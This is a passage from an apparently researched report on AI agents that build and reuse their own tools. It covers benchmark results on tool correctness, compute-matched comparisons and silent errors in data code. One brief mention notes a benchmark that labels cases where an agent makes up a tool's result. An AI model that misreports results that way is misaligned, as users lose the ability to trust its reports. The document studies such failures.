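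Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then switched off the import mode, so that the model never saw the toolbox, and kept the total at 15 programs per question. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, including number theory, where it went from 25.8% to 29.0%. It should have fallen if the toolbox were responsible for the gain. Accuracy did fall slightly in geometry, but the toolbox there contained only import lines.

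### Fifteen calls against one

In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TROVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) traced TroVE's improvement to the number of model calls rather than to tool reuse. TroVE made 15 calls per question, but the plain baseline had apparently made only one.

Extra calls help even without any tools. Suppose a model gets a problem right 30% of the time and its wrong answers are all different. In 15 attempts, the right answer should come up four or five times and will usually win the vote. If one method gets 15 attempts and the other gets one, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the library and how much from voting. Compute matching means giving both methods the same budget, here 15 calls.

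| Method | Calls per question | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline, as first reported | Apparently 1 | 12% |
| TroVE, as first reported | 15 | 20% |
| Plain baseline, rerun | 15 | 24% |
| TroVE, rerun | 15 | 22% |
| TroVE, rerun with corrected voting | 15 | 25% |

TroVE's paper describes one vote among all 15 programs, but its code chose one winner from each mode and then voted among the three winners, which threw away a lot of information. Correcting this mismatch added three points and put TroVE one point ahead of the baseline, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the same number of calls, TroVE took 148 hours to run and the baseline took 84, partly because the baseline could make its calls in larger batches.

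Choosing better among the 15 answers would help both methods far more than the toolbox does. At least one of the 15 programs was correct for 44% of questions with TroVE and 43% with the baseline, but the majority vote often picked a wrong answer.

Sesterhenn and colleagues also tried the baseline on three sets of table questions, which are closer to office work. With 15 calls, the baseline scored 46% on TabMWP, 25% on WTQ and 15% on HiTab, compared with TroVE's published scores of 47%, 21% and 18%. These are single runs, and the TroVE scores come from the uncorrected code, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

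The whole comparison used CodeLlama-7B, as the original experiments did. A small 2023 model may be bad at writing general functions or at recognising when a stored one applies, and a better model might benefit more from the same toolbox.

### LEGO-Prover with stronger models

LEGO-Prover, another library system from the same period, offers a test with newer models. It turns proofs written in English into formal proofs that Isabelle, a proof checker, can verify. Its library holds lemmas, small proved statements that can serve as steps in larger proofs. One part of the system attempts the problems and requests lemmas that might help. Another part proves those lemmas and tries to make the existing ones more useful. Since Isabelle checks each proof, errors in the library are less of a concern than errors in an agent's folder of Python scripts.

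LEGO-Prover's original runs produced over 20,000 lemmas. In their 2024 paper, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined the published logs of successful attempts and found that the system had supplied 1,233 of these lemmas to the model. Only one appeared word for word in two solutions. When they also counted lemmas with the same name, in case the model had edited the text, the total rose to six.

A follow-up paper, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), ran LEGO-Prover on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. With all three models, no lemma appeared word for word in more than one successful proof. GPT-4o-mini copied lemmas in 13 of its 189 successful proofs, but each of those lemmas was used for only one problem.

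A stored lemma might also help as a pattern, even if the model doesn't copy it exactly. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of each lemma's text appeared in the finished proofs. Lemmas the system had retrieved for the model matched at least one proof more closely than unretrieved lemmas did, so the model evidently drew on them. The difference disappeared when a lemma had to match two different proofs.

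With GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover still solved more problems than a simpler system, Draft-Sketch-Prove, when both had the same number of attempts (29.3% compared with 23.1%, on a fifth of the problems). But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computing because of the work on lemmas. When both systems used the same amount of computing, LEGO-Prover had time for nine attempts instead of 50, and its score fell to 23.8%, about the same as Draft-Sketch-Prove's. With o3-mini, each LEGO-Prover attempt used 14 times as much computing, and the same adjustment lowered its score from 27.8% to 15.3%, below Draft-Sketch-Prove's 19.4%. With GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover did worse than Draft-Sketch-Prove even with the same number of attempts.

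The GPT-4o and o3-mini tests covered only a small part of the benchmark, and the three critical papers are not fully independent because Berlot-Attwell is an author of all of them. Still, the count of reused lemmas was near zero with every model, and that count does not depend on small differences in accuracy.

### Merging and organising tools

One possible reason for low reuse is that agents write tools that are too narrow, which fills a large library with near-duplicates and makes the right tool hard to find. *ToolLibGen* (2025) tries to fix this by merging tools. The system writes tools for individual questions and groups them by topic. A coding agent then combines each group into a few general tools, and a reviewing agent checks that the new tools can still solve the original questions. In mathematics, this reduced 175,000 tools to 8,900.

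On new questions in science, mathematics and medicine, GPT-4.1 averaged 60.6% with the merged library, 57.2% with the unmerged tools, and 57.1% when reasoning in text without tools. The tools therefore barely helped until they were merged. The system also found the right tool more often after merging, and this advantage grew as the library got larger.

These results measure answer accuracy and retrieval accuracy, not how often a merged tool contributed to a second answer. A model can retrieve a tool without using it. Among 50 wrong answers that ToolLibGen's developers examined, the most common problem was that the model relied on its own reasoning instead of the information from the tool.

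Finding one good tool may also not be enough, since some tools only work after another tool has run. *LIBRA* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) addresses this problem for catalogues of supplied tools. If a user asks to move an alarm, an ordinary search finds the tool that updates alarms but may miss the login tool that has to run first, because the request doesn't mention logging in.

LIBRA looks for these links before any requests arrive. It runs one tool, passes the output to a second tool, and checks that the second tool works. It then returns to the same starting state and tries the second tool with a made-up value, or with no value if the input is optional. If that attempt fails, LIBRA infers that the second tool needs the first tool's output and records the link.

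LIBRA raised the share of required tools in the search results by an average of 7.9 points across three benchmarks. Its tests did not measure whether agents completed more tasks, and developers wrote the tools, so the results don't show whether agents reuse tools of their own. The method could probably work for a self-built library too, as long as the tools can run safely in a sandbox.

### Office work repeats more

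Competition mathematics, which the studies of TroVE and LEGO-Prover used, may be a poor place to look for reuse. Its problems are deliberately varied, and standard Python packages already cover many of the steps they share. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect this themselves. Office and operations work involves reading the same kinds of file and using the same few applications every day, so a saved tool should be useful more often.

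The reply is right about reuse. In the experiment by Mak and colleagues, agents created 75 tools and used 42 of them in later tasks. The most popular, a script called `extract_text.py`, appeared in 254 of the 960 runs on APEX-Agents. Another script, for working with files in the company's cloud storage, appeared in 122 of the 348 runs on TheAgentCompany. Reuse was far more common than on MATH, where there were three cases in 3,201 questions, though the instructions in this experiment encouraged agents to build and reuse tools.

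But the reuse did not make the agents more successful, and it saved hardly any money:

| Benchmark and model | Tools created | Used in later tasks | Average cost per task, bash alone → with saved tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 | 12 | $0.37 → $0.35 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 12 | 6 | $0.56 → $0.61 |
| APEX-Agents, Claude Opus 4.8 | 32 | 14 | $0.48 → $0.50 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 | $0.40 → $0.44 |

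These averages include the cost of building the tools, since the agents wrote them during the tasks. In three of the four cases, the library cost more than it saved. GPT-5.5 reused all ten of its tools on APEX-Agents and still spent 10% more per task. Its calls to saved tools also succeeded less often than its newly written code (80.1% vs. 86.2%), mostly because of rejected arguments.

One explanation is that a strong model can write a text extractor in a few lines, so saving one avoids little work, and the agent still has to find the saved tool and call it correctly. If so, saved tools should be more useful when they are hard to write or when a cheaper model can use them, as in LATM.

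Two other papers also report frequent reuse. Lu and colleagues found that rival methods used most of their tools only once or twice on science problems, while their own method, which splits tools into small functions such as unit conversions, used many of them 10 to 50 times or more. In *LAGO* (2026), agents took 79% to 86% of their routines for parts of a task from a library. The paper warns that this measures how often agents retrieved a routine, not whether it helped. A fair test of that would replace the stored content with something useless and leave the rest of the system unchanged. *EvoClawBench* includes a small test of this kind, with one run on four tasks. An empty skill raised the score by 19.84 points and an irrelevant one raised it by 1.52. The numbers are very noisy with so few tasks, but they show that a score can rise when the library contains nothing useful.

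None of these experiments quite matches the sales job, where nearly the same files arrive every month. The tasks in TheAgentCompany and APEX-Agents share applications and file types, but each requires something different. *ReproBridge* is closer because its cost estimate assumes that agents repeat exactly the same work. There, the packages cut the cost of each round by about 24%. Libraries can therefore probably save money on highly repetitive jobs, but the saving may be modest and take many repetitions to appear.

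Frequent reuse can also mean that an agent keeps going back to a defective tool. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) therefore counts reuse separately for tasks that pass and tasks that fail.

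## How often do self-built tools work when tested directly?

Most of the experiments so far judged tools by the final answer, which also depends on how the agent uses the tool. In the sales job, `load_export()` could be correct, and the agent could still get the totals wrong by filtering out the negative amounts before adding up. Or the function could lose every refund, and the agent could still get the totals right by noticing that revenue looks too high and working them out another way from the files. If the files happened to contain no refunds, the faulty function would give the right totals without the agent correcting anything.

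In *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents build tools for answering questions from large collections of data files and write a guide to using them. On the KramaBench benchmark, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 72.5% with the tools and the guide, and 68.7% without the guide. Yang and colleagues think the agent didn't know how to use the tools without the guide.

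In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents code libraries written by other agents and found that they often bypassed them. The researchers examined 13,562 lines of code in which agents had rebuilt something for themselves. In 41% of those lines, the library already covered the job, but its version was broken or hard to find.

*ToolFailBench* (2026) tests whether agents ignore what their tools return. A mock tool returns a value that contradicts what the model would probably have answered from memory, so the final answer shows whether the agent used the tool's value or its own memory. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in five professional fields and also labels cases where the agent skips a tool it needs or makes up a result.

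The evaluations above test how agents use tools. Testing a self-built tool itself requires running it separately from the agent on inputs with known results. Two benchmarks from 2026, Tool-Genesis and EvolveTool-Bench, do this.

### The four levels of Tool-Genesis

Tool-Genesis, a benchmark published in March 2026, is built from existing MCP servers. Its developers removed servers that would not run, nearly duplicated another, or needed an outside account. That left 86 servers with 508 tools, for which the benchmark has 9,441 unit tests. The model writes its own version of each server from a description alone, and the benchmark judges that version against the original.

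The benchmark judges each new server at four levels:

1. **Launch.** The list of tools has to be in the right format, and the server has to start. The benchmark tries to start it three times and records the share of attempts that succeed.
2. **Interface.** The benchmark pairs the new tools with the original ones by the similarity of their names and parameters.
3. **Unit tests.** The benchmark calls the tools with set inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Some tests use invalid or unusual inputs.
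4. **Tasks.** A fixed agent, running the small open model Qwen3-14B, attempts the same tasks with the new server and with the original. A language model grades both attempts.

The interface score is an F1 score, which penalises both missing tools and surplus ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the new tools that match an original, and $R$ is the share of the originals that have a match. If the original server has four tools and the model writes five, and three of them match, then $P$ is 0.6, $R$ is 0.75 and the score is 0.67.

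The basic score for a unit test is lenient. Half of it measures whether the result has the same fields as the expected result, regardless of their values, and the other half measures how similar the two results are as text. Suppose a test of `load_export()` expects a refund of −250 for the North region and the function returns 250, which means a sale. The fields are identical and the text differs by one character, so the function would get close to full marks. Tool-Genesis also reports a score under stricter matching, which is a better guide to whether the tools are correct.

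### Most servers start, but most strict tests fail

The benchmark tested each model both on writing the server in one pass and on writing it with up to ten steps to run it, read the errors and make repairs. The table lists the one-pass score first, and all scores run from 0 to 1. The newest models listed date from the end of 2025.

| Model | Server starts | Interface | Strict unit tests | Task success |
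|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.759 → 0.941 | 0.688 → 0.867 | 0.161 → 0.246 | 0.372 → 0.604 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.140 → 0.977 | 0.116 → 0.912 | 0.037 → 0.255 | 0.103 → 0.581 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.372 → 0.976 | 0.342 → 0.898 | 0.087 → 0.235 | 0.215 → 0.585 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.400 → 0.744 | 0.365 → 0.702 | 0.129 → 0.195 | 0.224 → 0.449 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.012 → 0.964 | 0.012 → 0.821 | 0.000 → 0.180 | 0.012 → 0.472 |

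These scores come from the main results table in the Tool-Genesis paper, but parts of the paper's text contradict them. In the text, Gemini 3 Flash's strict score after repair is 0.726, nearly three times the figure in the table. That is also well above the model's lenient-matching score in the table, 0.448, so the table is more plausible.

Repair makes servers much more likely to start. Claude Haiku 3.5 got one of 86 servers running in a single pass, and nearly all of them with repairs. Strict correctness rose much less, and no model scored above 0.255 on it.

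A rough calculation suggests that repair did little for the tools that were already running. If a server that doesn't start fails all its tests, we can divide the strict score by the share of servers that start. This gives the average strict score among the servers that run:

| Model | One pass | With repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
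| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Once a server was running, its tools scored about 25% on the strict tests, with or without repairs. For Gemini 3 Flash, nearly all of the improvement from repairs came from getting more servers to start. The comparison is slightly unfair to repairs, because the servers that start only after repairs are probably the harder ones. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a server that crashes produces an error message the model can use, while a tool that returns the wrong value may show no sign of a problem.

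The paper also reports how many attempts pass each level in turn. With repairs, the largest Qwen3 model passed the first level 91% of the time and all four levels 30% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter version did so 65% and 9% of the time. Most failures came at the unit tests and the tasks.

### How tasks succeed with tools that fail

GPT-5.1's servers scored 0.604 for task success after repairs, but only 0.246 on the strict tests. The agent could complete most of its tasks even though its tools scored poorly on the strict tests.

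One reason is that each task uses only a small part of a server. The instructions for generating tasks specify a realistic question that focuses on one tool, while the unit tests cover all the tools, with both ordinary and awkward inputs. An agent using a server with one good tool and four bad ones would still succeed whenever the task needed the good one.

The strict tests may also fail usable tools. The model sees only a general description of the server, which may not specify the field names in the results. If the original tool returns `amount` and the new one returns `net_amount`, a strict comparison could count that as a failure, even though an agent would understand the result. Some of the gap between 0.246 and 1 therefore probably comes from wrong guesses about an unstated format, but it is hard to tell how much from the scores.

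The grading is another possible reason. While building the benchmark, the developers used a language model to judge example runs. Its instructions, which are printed in the paper, were to ignore intermediate mistakes and to accept a working fallback, such as clear manual steps, if a tool failed. If the model that graded the final tasks had similar instructions, an agent could get credit for a task after giving up on the tool.

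Finally, 0.604 does not mean that the agent completed 60% of the tasks. According to the paper's appendix, the score for each task compares how far the agent fell short with the two servers:

$$\text{task success} = \frac{1 - s_{\text{original}}}{1 - s_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $s$ is the grade, from 0 to 1, that the agent earned with each server, and the paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The formula is meant to avoid penalizing a new server for tasks that Qwen3-14B cannot do even with the original. That is sensible, but the formula gives odd results. Grades of 0.8 with the original and 0.6 with the new server give a score of 0.5, but so do grades of 0.5 and 0, even though the new server was useless in that case. If the agent does a task perfectly with the original, the new server gets 0 however good it is.

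The developers may have calculated task success differently from this formula. Under the formula, a server that never starts could still score fairly high on difficult tasks, but Claude Haiku 3.5's one-pass servers scored 0.012, exactly the share that started. It is safest to use task success here only to rank models.

The developers also measured how well the earlier levels predict success on the tasks. For the largest Qwen3 model in a single pass, their alignment measure was only 0.14 for the strict tests and 0.19 for the interface. With repairs, alignment reached 0.58. The single-pass scores were bound to be low because the measure counts every score of zero against the tests, and most of this model's one-pass servers never started. The low scores therefore don't show that unit tests are a poor guide to usefulness.

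### EvolveTool-Bench and its eleven-task sessions

Tool-Genesis asks a model to write tools from a description, with no larger job to finish. EvolveTool-Bench comes closer to the way agents build tools in practice. Its tasks come in sessions of 11, and the agent keeps its tools from one task to the next within a session. The benchmark has nine sessions, or 99 tasks, in which agents decode unfamiliar data formats, work with web services or do numerical calculations. Each task has a role, which the sales job can illustrate:

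| Role | Tasks per session | What it would be in the sales job |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3 | Use the tools that came with the session |
| Gap | 2 | Read a type of export that no existing tool can read |
| Variant | 2 | Read a similar export with different columns |
| Composition | 1 | Combine the export reader with another tool |
| Regression | 1 | Read the first type of export again, now that the library has grown |
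| Adversarial | 2 | Read an export that is damaged or empty |

*Beyond Task Completion*, the paper behind the benchmark, gives each tool a Tool Quality Score. The scores it prints for individual tools fit a plain average of four measures:

$$\text{TQS} = \frac{C + R + G + Q}{4}$$

$C$ is correctness on hidden tests, $R$ is robustness (whether the tool avoids crashing on awkward inputs), $G$ is generality and $Q$ is code quality. A second score, Library Health, covers the whole collection and combines correct reuse, duplication, the share of tools in use, success at composition and regression tasks, and a check based on the hidden tests.

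Because the quality score weights its components equally, a tool can score well even if its output is never correct. One agent running Claude Sonnet wrote `compute_crc32`, a function meant to calculate a checksum (a number used to detect damaged data). It got 0 for correctness and 1 for everything else, so its quality score was 0.75. A function for fetching web pages passed half of its hidden tests but scored only 0.62.

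In the first version of the benchmark, from April 2026, all the systems completed between 63.6% and 68.2% of the tasks, and tool quality averaged about 0.34. The low quality score suggests that the similar completion rates are not good evidence that the systems were equally good or that their tools mostly worked. Almost none of the tools need have been correct to produce this average, because a tool that is never correct, is robust half the time, has no generality and has fairly tidy code scores about 0.34.

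The best-scoring system in that version was ARISE, which was written by one of the benchmark's authors. The *ARISE* project page describes it as a software layer that developers can add to an existing agent. When the agent fails at a task, ARISE looks for a missing capability, writes a Python tool to provide it, checks the tool in a sandbox and adds it to the library without asking a person. In the page's example, ARISE starts this process based on whether the task succeeded, and it uses a cheap model to write the tools.

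The shared authorship doesn't make the result wrong, but the evidence for ranking the systems was weak for other reasons. The gap between the highest and lowest completion rates was four or five tasks out of 99, and the first version had no significance tests. Some systems also made very few tools. In runs with Claude Sonnet, one version of ARISE ended nine sessions with 15 tools and an adaptation of CREATOR ended with 18, so one or two good tools could noticeably change a system's average.

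A later comparison in the same paper, which reports confidence intervals, shows no clear winner between ARISE and an adaptation of CREATOR. The ARISE version scored 12.0 points higher on library health than an agent that made no tools, and the CREATOR adaptation scored 15.2 points higher, but their intervals overlap heavily. The agent that made no tools is also a weak baseline, because the measure rewards reusing tools.

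### Hidden tests on 222 tools

The July 2026 revision of *Beyond Task Completion* includes a much more direct test. It counts only tasks whose results a program can check, because grading the others by a rule of thumb, such as whether the answer is long or plausible enough, can inflate completion rates. The test has 51 graded tasks in eight sessions. Three tool-building systems each ran the full set three times using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, and completed between 31% and 34% of the tasks.

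The researchers saved every tool's code and ran it on inputs the agent had never seen, typically 11 per tool. Of the 222 tools, 215 (96.8%) gave no correct outputs.

| System | Tools | Tools with no correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a tool in one attempt | 119 | 119 |
| Adaptation of ToolMaker | 19 | 19 |
| Adaptation of CREATOR | 84 | 77 |

An agent using Claude Sonnet wrote `decode_abr_format` to read a binary file format, and completion in that session reached 95%, but the tool failed on all 12 hidden inputs for the same format. The paper attributes this to the difference between the two sets of inputs. During the session, the tool only has to handle the file the agent designed it around, while the hidden inputs cover everything a tool for that format ought to handle.

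Tests that no tool could pass would produce the same numbers, so the researchers wrote their own version of each tool to check that the hidden tests were passable. Their versions passed every test once they had fixed two that were impossible to pass, and those fixes changed none of the agents' scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 itself wrote a fully correct tool for checking records against a set of rules in all three runs.

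These checks show that a correct tool could pass, but a tool that scored zero may still have been right for the job it did. Another zero in the Sonnet runs went to `hmac_sha256`, a function that computes a standard kind of digital signature. Python's own library can do this in one line, so a strong model would be unlikely to get it wrong every time. But the hidden tests belong to the capability that the task called for. If the task was to sign and send a whole web request, a correct function for one step of it could fail every test. The researchers knew what the tests required, so their own versions would not have this problem.

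The 96.8% figure is therefore probably an overestimate of how many tools were useless. But mismatched tests can't explain all of it, because some of the tools that scored zero, such as `decode_abr_format`, were clearly meant to do exactly what the tests required.

*Beyond Task Completion* also describes the failing tools as executing cleanly, but their average robustness was only about 0.53, meaning they handled roughly half of the awkward inputs without crashing. Some tools avoid crashing by catching the error and returning an ordinary-looking value, such as the −1 that `compute_crc32` returns.

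### What is known about newer models

The leading models of late 2026 appear to have no published results from direct tests of the tools they build. Neither Tool-Genesis nor EvolveTool-Bench has scores for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, and newer studies of self-built tools mostly measure something else. These models are much better programmers than GPT-5.1 or Claude Haiku 4.5, so their tools are very likely correct more often, though nobody has shown how much more often.

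High pass rates in newer papers can be misleading, because agents often write the tests as well as the tools. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026) reports on agents that build tools for operating a phone. Of 121 proposed tools, 113 passed their generated tests, and 90.2% of the calls to them finished without an error. With two other ways of generating the tests, only 101 and 82 tools passed, so the pass rate evidently depends a lot on the tests. The agents' task success rate was also about the same with 113 tools (79.2%) as with 101 (78.6%).

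The study by Orlanski and colleagues is the closest thing to a test of late-2026 models. In September 2026, they asked several leading models to design 15 code libraries, including one for building command-line programs. Three cheaper models then used each library to write programs. The researchers tested these programs and compared them with short programs by experts. A program scores higher on simplicity when it is closer to the expert's in size and complexity.

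| Who wrote the library | Tests passed by the programs | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.6% | 64.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.1% | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.9% | 42.0 |
| People (an established library) | 85.4% | 61.5 |
| Nobody (no library) | 86.4% | 46.3 |

The programs passed about the same share of tests with any of the libraries or with none, so pass rates alone don't show how the libraries differed. They differed in how much code the cheaper models had to write themselves. With DeepSeek V4 Pro's libraries, the programs were more complicated than with no library.

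Orlanski and colleagues also examined why programs were longer than the experts' versions. In 64% of the cases they sampled, the library had roughly the right function, but it was too rigid or needed too much extra code. A missing function explained another 14%. All library faults together accounted for 82%, so bugs in the library explained at most about 4%. That low share is mildly encouraging about correctness, but the analysis covered only excess code, and a bug may be more likely to make a program fail than to make it longer.

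Missing features could still lower a library's score. Of 33 command-line libraries, 24 had no easy way to accept a shortened option, such as `--verb` for `--verbose`. On problems that needed this, those libraries scored 16.7 points lower than the others on a measure combining correctness and simplicity. The specification called for a full-featured library but did not mention shortened options.

Unlike `load_export()`, these libraries were the models' entire task. The models had a written specification and up to four hours to design each one. An agent that writes a tool partway through another job has less guidance and a reason to move on quickly.

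The October 2026 study by Yang and colleagues is closer to the sales job because its agents build tools for finding and cleaning messy data without knowing the right answers. Their system, TEAL, reruns the agent with each new tool on the questions that led the agent to build it. TEAL keeps the tool if, in at least one rerun, the agent uses it and still finishes in about the same number of steps. If the answer changes, another model compares the old and new runs, and TEAL rejects the tool if the evidence favours the old answer.

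This seems to be a good way to choose useful tools. With a limit of 15 steps per question, Sonnet 5 scored 57.5% with TEAL's tools on LakeQA, a set of questions about 4,180 tables, compared with 35.8% without them. On KramaBench, giving TEAL the correct answers while it was choosing tools raised the final score by only 0.2 points. But these scores only measure answers, and a tool could pass the rerun and still have a bug that none of those questions triggered.

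Yang and colleagues also ran ISE, an earlier method that keeps any tool that runs without an error. With ISE's tools, Sonnet 5 scored 25.8% on LakeQA, ten points worse than with no tools. One of the tools searched the data files line by line. ISE had kept it after a single successful run on a simple search. In the final test, 121 of the tool's 126 calls timed out.

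## How can a tool run without error and still give a wrong answer?

A silent error is a wrong result that comes without a crash or a warning. `load_export()` has one in the line that converts the amounts to numbers:

```python
df["amount"] = pd.to_numeric(df["amount"], errors="coerce")
```

With `errors="coerce"`, pandas replaces anything it can't read as a number with a missing value. Without that setting, a single unreadable entry would stop the job with an error. An agent has a decent reason to use the setting, since exports often contain stray entries such as "n/a".

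Suppose one text file lists three amounts for the North region: 500.00, 1,200.00 and (120.00). Accountants often write negative numbers in brackets, so the last entry is a refund of 120. As it stands, the line also loses the 1,200.00, because of the comma. If the agent tries the function on this file, it will probably notice that a large sale has disappeared, and add a step that strips commas:

```python
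text = df["amount"].astype(str).str.replace(",", "")
df["amount"] = pd.to_numeric(text, errors="coerce")
```

This rescues the sale but not the refund:

| In the file | After stripping commas | After conversion | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500.00 | 500.00 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,200.00 | 1200.00 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| (120.00) | (120.00) | missing | −120 |

Pandas skips missing values by default when it adds up a column, so the total is 1,700 instead of 1,580, about 7.6% too high. The return code is 0, the table still has three rows, and 1,700 is a plausible number.

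The error then carries into the regional table, which lists North at 1,700. If South sold 1,650 and had no refunds, North ranks first in the table when South should. The agent writes in its summary that North brought in the most net revenue, and anyone who checks the summary against the table will find that they agree.

Over 40 months, the error could look like a trend. An Excel workbook usually stores this refund as −120 and only displays the brackets, so the function reads it correctly there. Suppose the company sells 100,000 and refunds 7,000 every month, and it switches from software that exports text files to software that exports workbooks. A chart of net revenue would show a fall from 100,000 to 93,000 in the month of the switch, and someone might spend a week looking for the reason.

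A test with one bracketed amount would catch the defect, but the agent has to think of brackets first.

### Five causes

The lost refund is a case of misread input. Silent errors in data work have several other causes, and the sales job could suffer from all of them:

| Cause | Data | What the code does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread input | A refund written as (120.00) | Treats it as missing | 1,700 instead of 1,580 |
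| Unstated convention | A sale of 300 with a blank territory | Drops it, as pandas does by default when it groups rows | The regions add up to 300 less than the company's revenue |
| Wrong statistical choice | Refunds on 10 of 100 orders in May and 10 of 1,000 in June | Averages the two monthly rates | A refund rate of 5.5% instead of 1.8% |
| Mismatch between tool and caller | A tool returns sales of 1,700 and refunds of −120 | Subtracts the refunds, as though they were positive | 1,820 instead of 1,580 |
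| Data that changes later | August's export repeats a July sale of 500 | Adds it again | 1,000 instead of 500 |

A tool can misread its input without raising an error. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task that involves averaging a measure of magnetic activity across three files with no header row. By default, pandas uses the first row of a file as the column names, so code that keeps this default turns a row of measurements into column names. When the code merges the files, the resulting table is 260 times too large, and pandas raises no exception.

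A cleaning rule can also work on most rows and fail on the rest. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, built a benchmark with deliberately messy databases. In one column of contract amounts, a row might contain `1500000`, `1.5M`, "one million five hundred thousand dollars" or `$1,050,000 + $450,000`. The agents extracted values from free text almost entirely with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. A pattern based on 20 rows can easily miss a format that first appears in row 5,000.

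DABStep, a benchmark of 450 questions about payments data, many of them about fees, is hard in large part because of unstated conventions. In its table of fee rules, an empty cell means that the rule applies to every value of that field. Suppose one rule covers card scheme A and another has an empty cell for the scheme. A payment on scheme A may match both, but a query for rules where the scheme equals A finds only the first. The query runs without error, but the resulting fee may be wrong.

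The benchmark's manual explains the convention, but agents often fail to apply it. Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, compared agents that had the whole manual in their prompt with agents that could look up definitions based on it as needed. GPT-5.6 Sol included all the fee conditions a task required in only 4% of its queries when the manual was in its prompt, but in up to 98% when it could look up the definitions. Since the model could apply the rule, explaining a convention in a long document may not be enough to get an agent to apply it.

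Statistical choices can be wrong even when the code reads every value correctly. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives two examples, reporting total revenue when a decision depends on revenue per customer and selecting patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date.

### When the data changes later

A tool that works correctly when the agent writes it can give wrong answers a month later. *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with 11 models and 40 tasks. In each task, an agent wrote a script that updates a table whenever a new batch of data arrives. The agent had up to three turns to make the script pass a check on one fixed set of data.

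After the agent had stopped, Kothari ran the script again on the same records, but some arrived late, twice or out of order, or arrived again after a crash. None of this should affect the final table:

$$\text{final state}(\text{pipeline}, \text{schedule}) = \text{batch recompute}(\text{complete log})$$

The pipeline is the agent's script, the schedule is the order and timing of the deliveries, and the right-hand side is the table calculated from all the records at once. Crashing and producing the wrong table count as different kinds of failure.

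| Model | Passed the fixed check | Silently wrong later, among those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 48.2% |
| Codestral | 86.0% | 79.2% |

Repeated records caused more failures than records in the wrong order. Sonnet 5's scripts passed the harder of two ordering tests 98.9% of the time, but passed the hardest test with repeated records only 51.8% of the time. A repeated record changes a sum, as in the sales job, but not a maximum.

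Warning Sonnet 5 about these hazards cut its silent failures from 48.2% to 10.5%. However, its crash rate rose from 9.0% to 37.0%, so the overall failure rate fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%. That is still an improvement, because somebody will notice a crash.

The tasks are designed to expose this weakness, so the rates don't apply to data work in general. The instructions also didn't cover late or repeated records. Kothari considers handling them a basic engineering skill, which seems fair for a script that runs every day. But four practising engineers given the same instructions for five of the tasks also made mistakes, mostly with records in the wrong order.

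### How many failures are silent?

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) audited the failures of DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own plans and results. Running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent attempted 1,054 tasks from three data-science benchmarks, DABStep, KramaBench and DA-Code, and scored zero on 580 of them. In 405 of those 580 runs (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking answer that was wrong, and in 84 it delivered nothing.

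In one task, the agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying how to match the rows, so the merge paired each entry in one list with every entry in the other. This produced a well-formed table with 25 rows instead of five.

Yan and colleagues then built RADAR, a system that compares each step of an analysis with what it has recorded about the data. If an agent filters a column for "United States" but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the step and shows the agent the full list of values. It also rejects merges like the one that produced 25 rows.

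With RADAR, silent errors fell from 405 to 289. Errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, but errors in choosing data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. This makes sense because software can detect that a merge has no matching condition much more easily than that the user meant a different year.

Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, measured silent errors with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5. The model wrote programs to answer 30 questions using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, with three runs per question. Necula varied what the model received:

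| What Sonnet 5 received | Programs that ran | Silently wrong, among those that ran | Correct, among all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the dataset's name | 71 of 90 | 64.8% | 27.8% |
| A description of the dataset as well | 69 of 90 | 33.3% | 51.1% |
| The description, and up to two retries with error messages | 90 of 90 | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| The description, and up to two retries without error messages | 87 of 90 | 20.7% | 76.7% |

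The description helped mainly because it explained the dataset's codes. Without the description, 39 of the 90 runs selected the wrong data, compared with four when the model had it.

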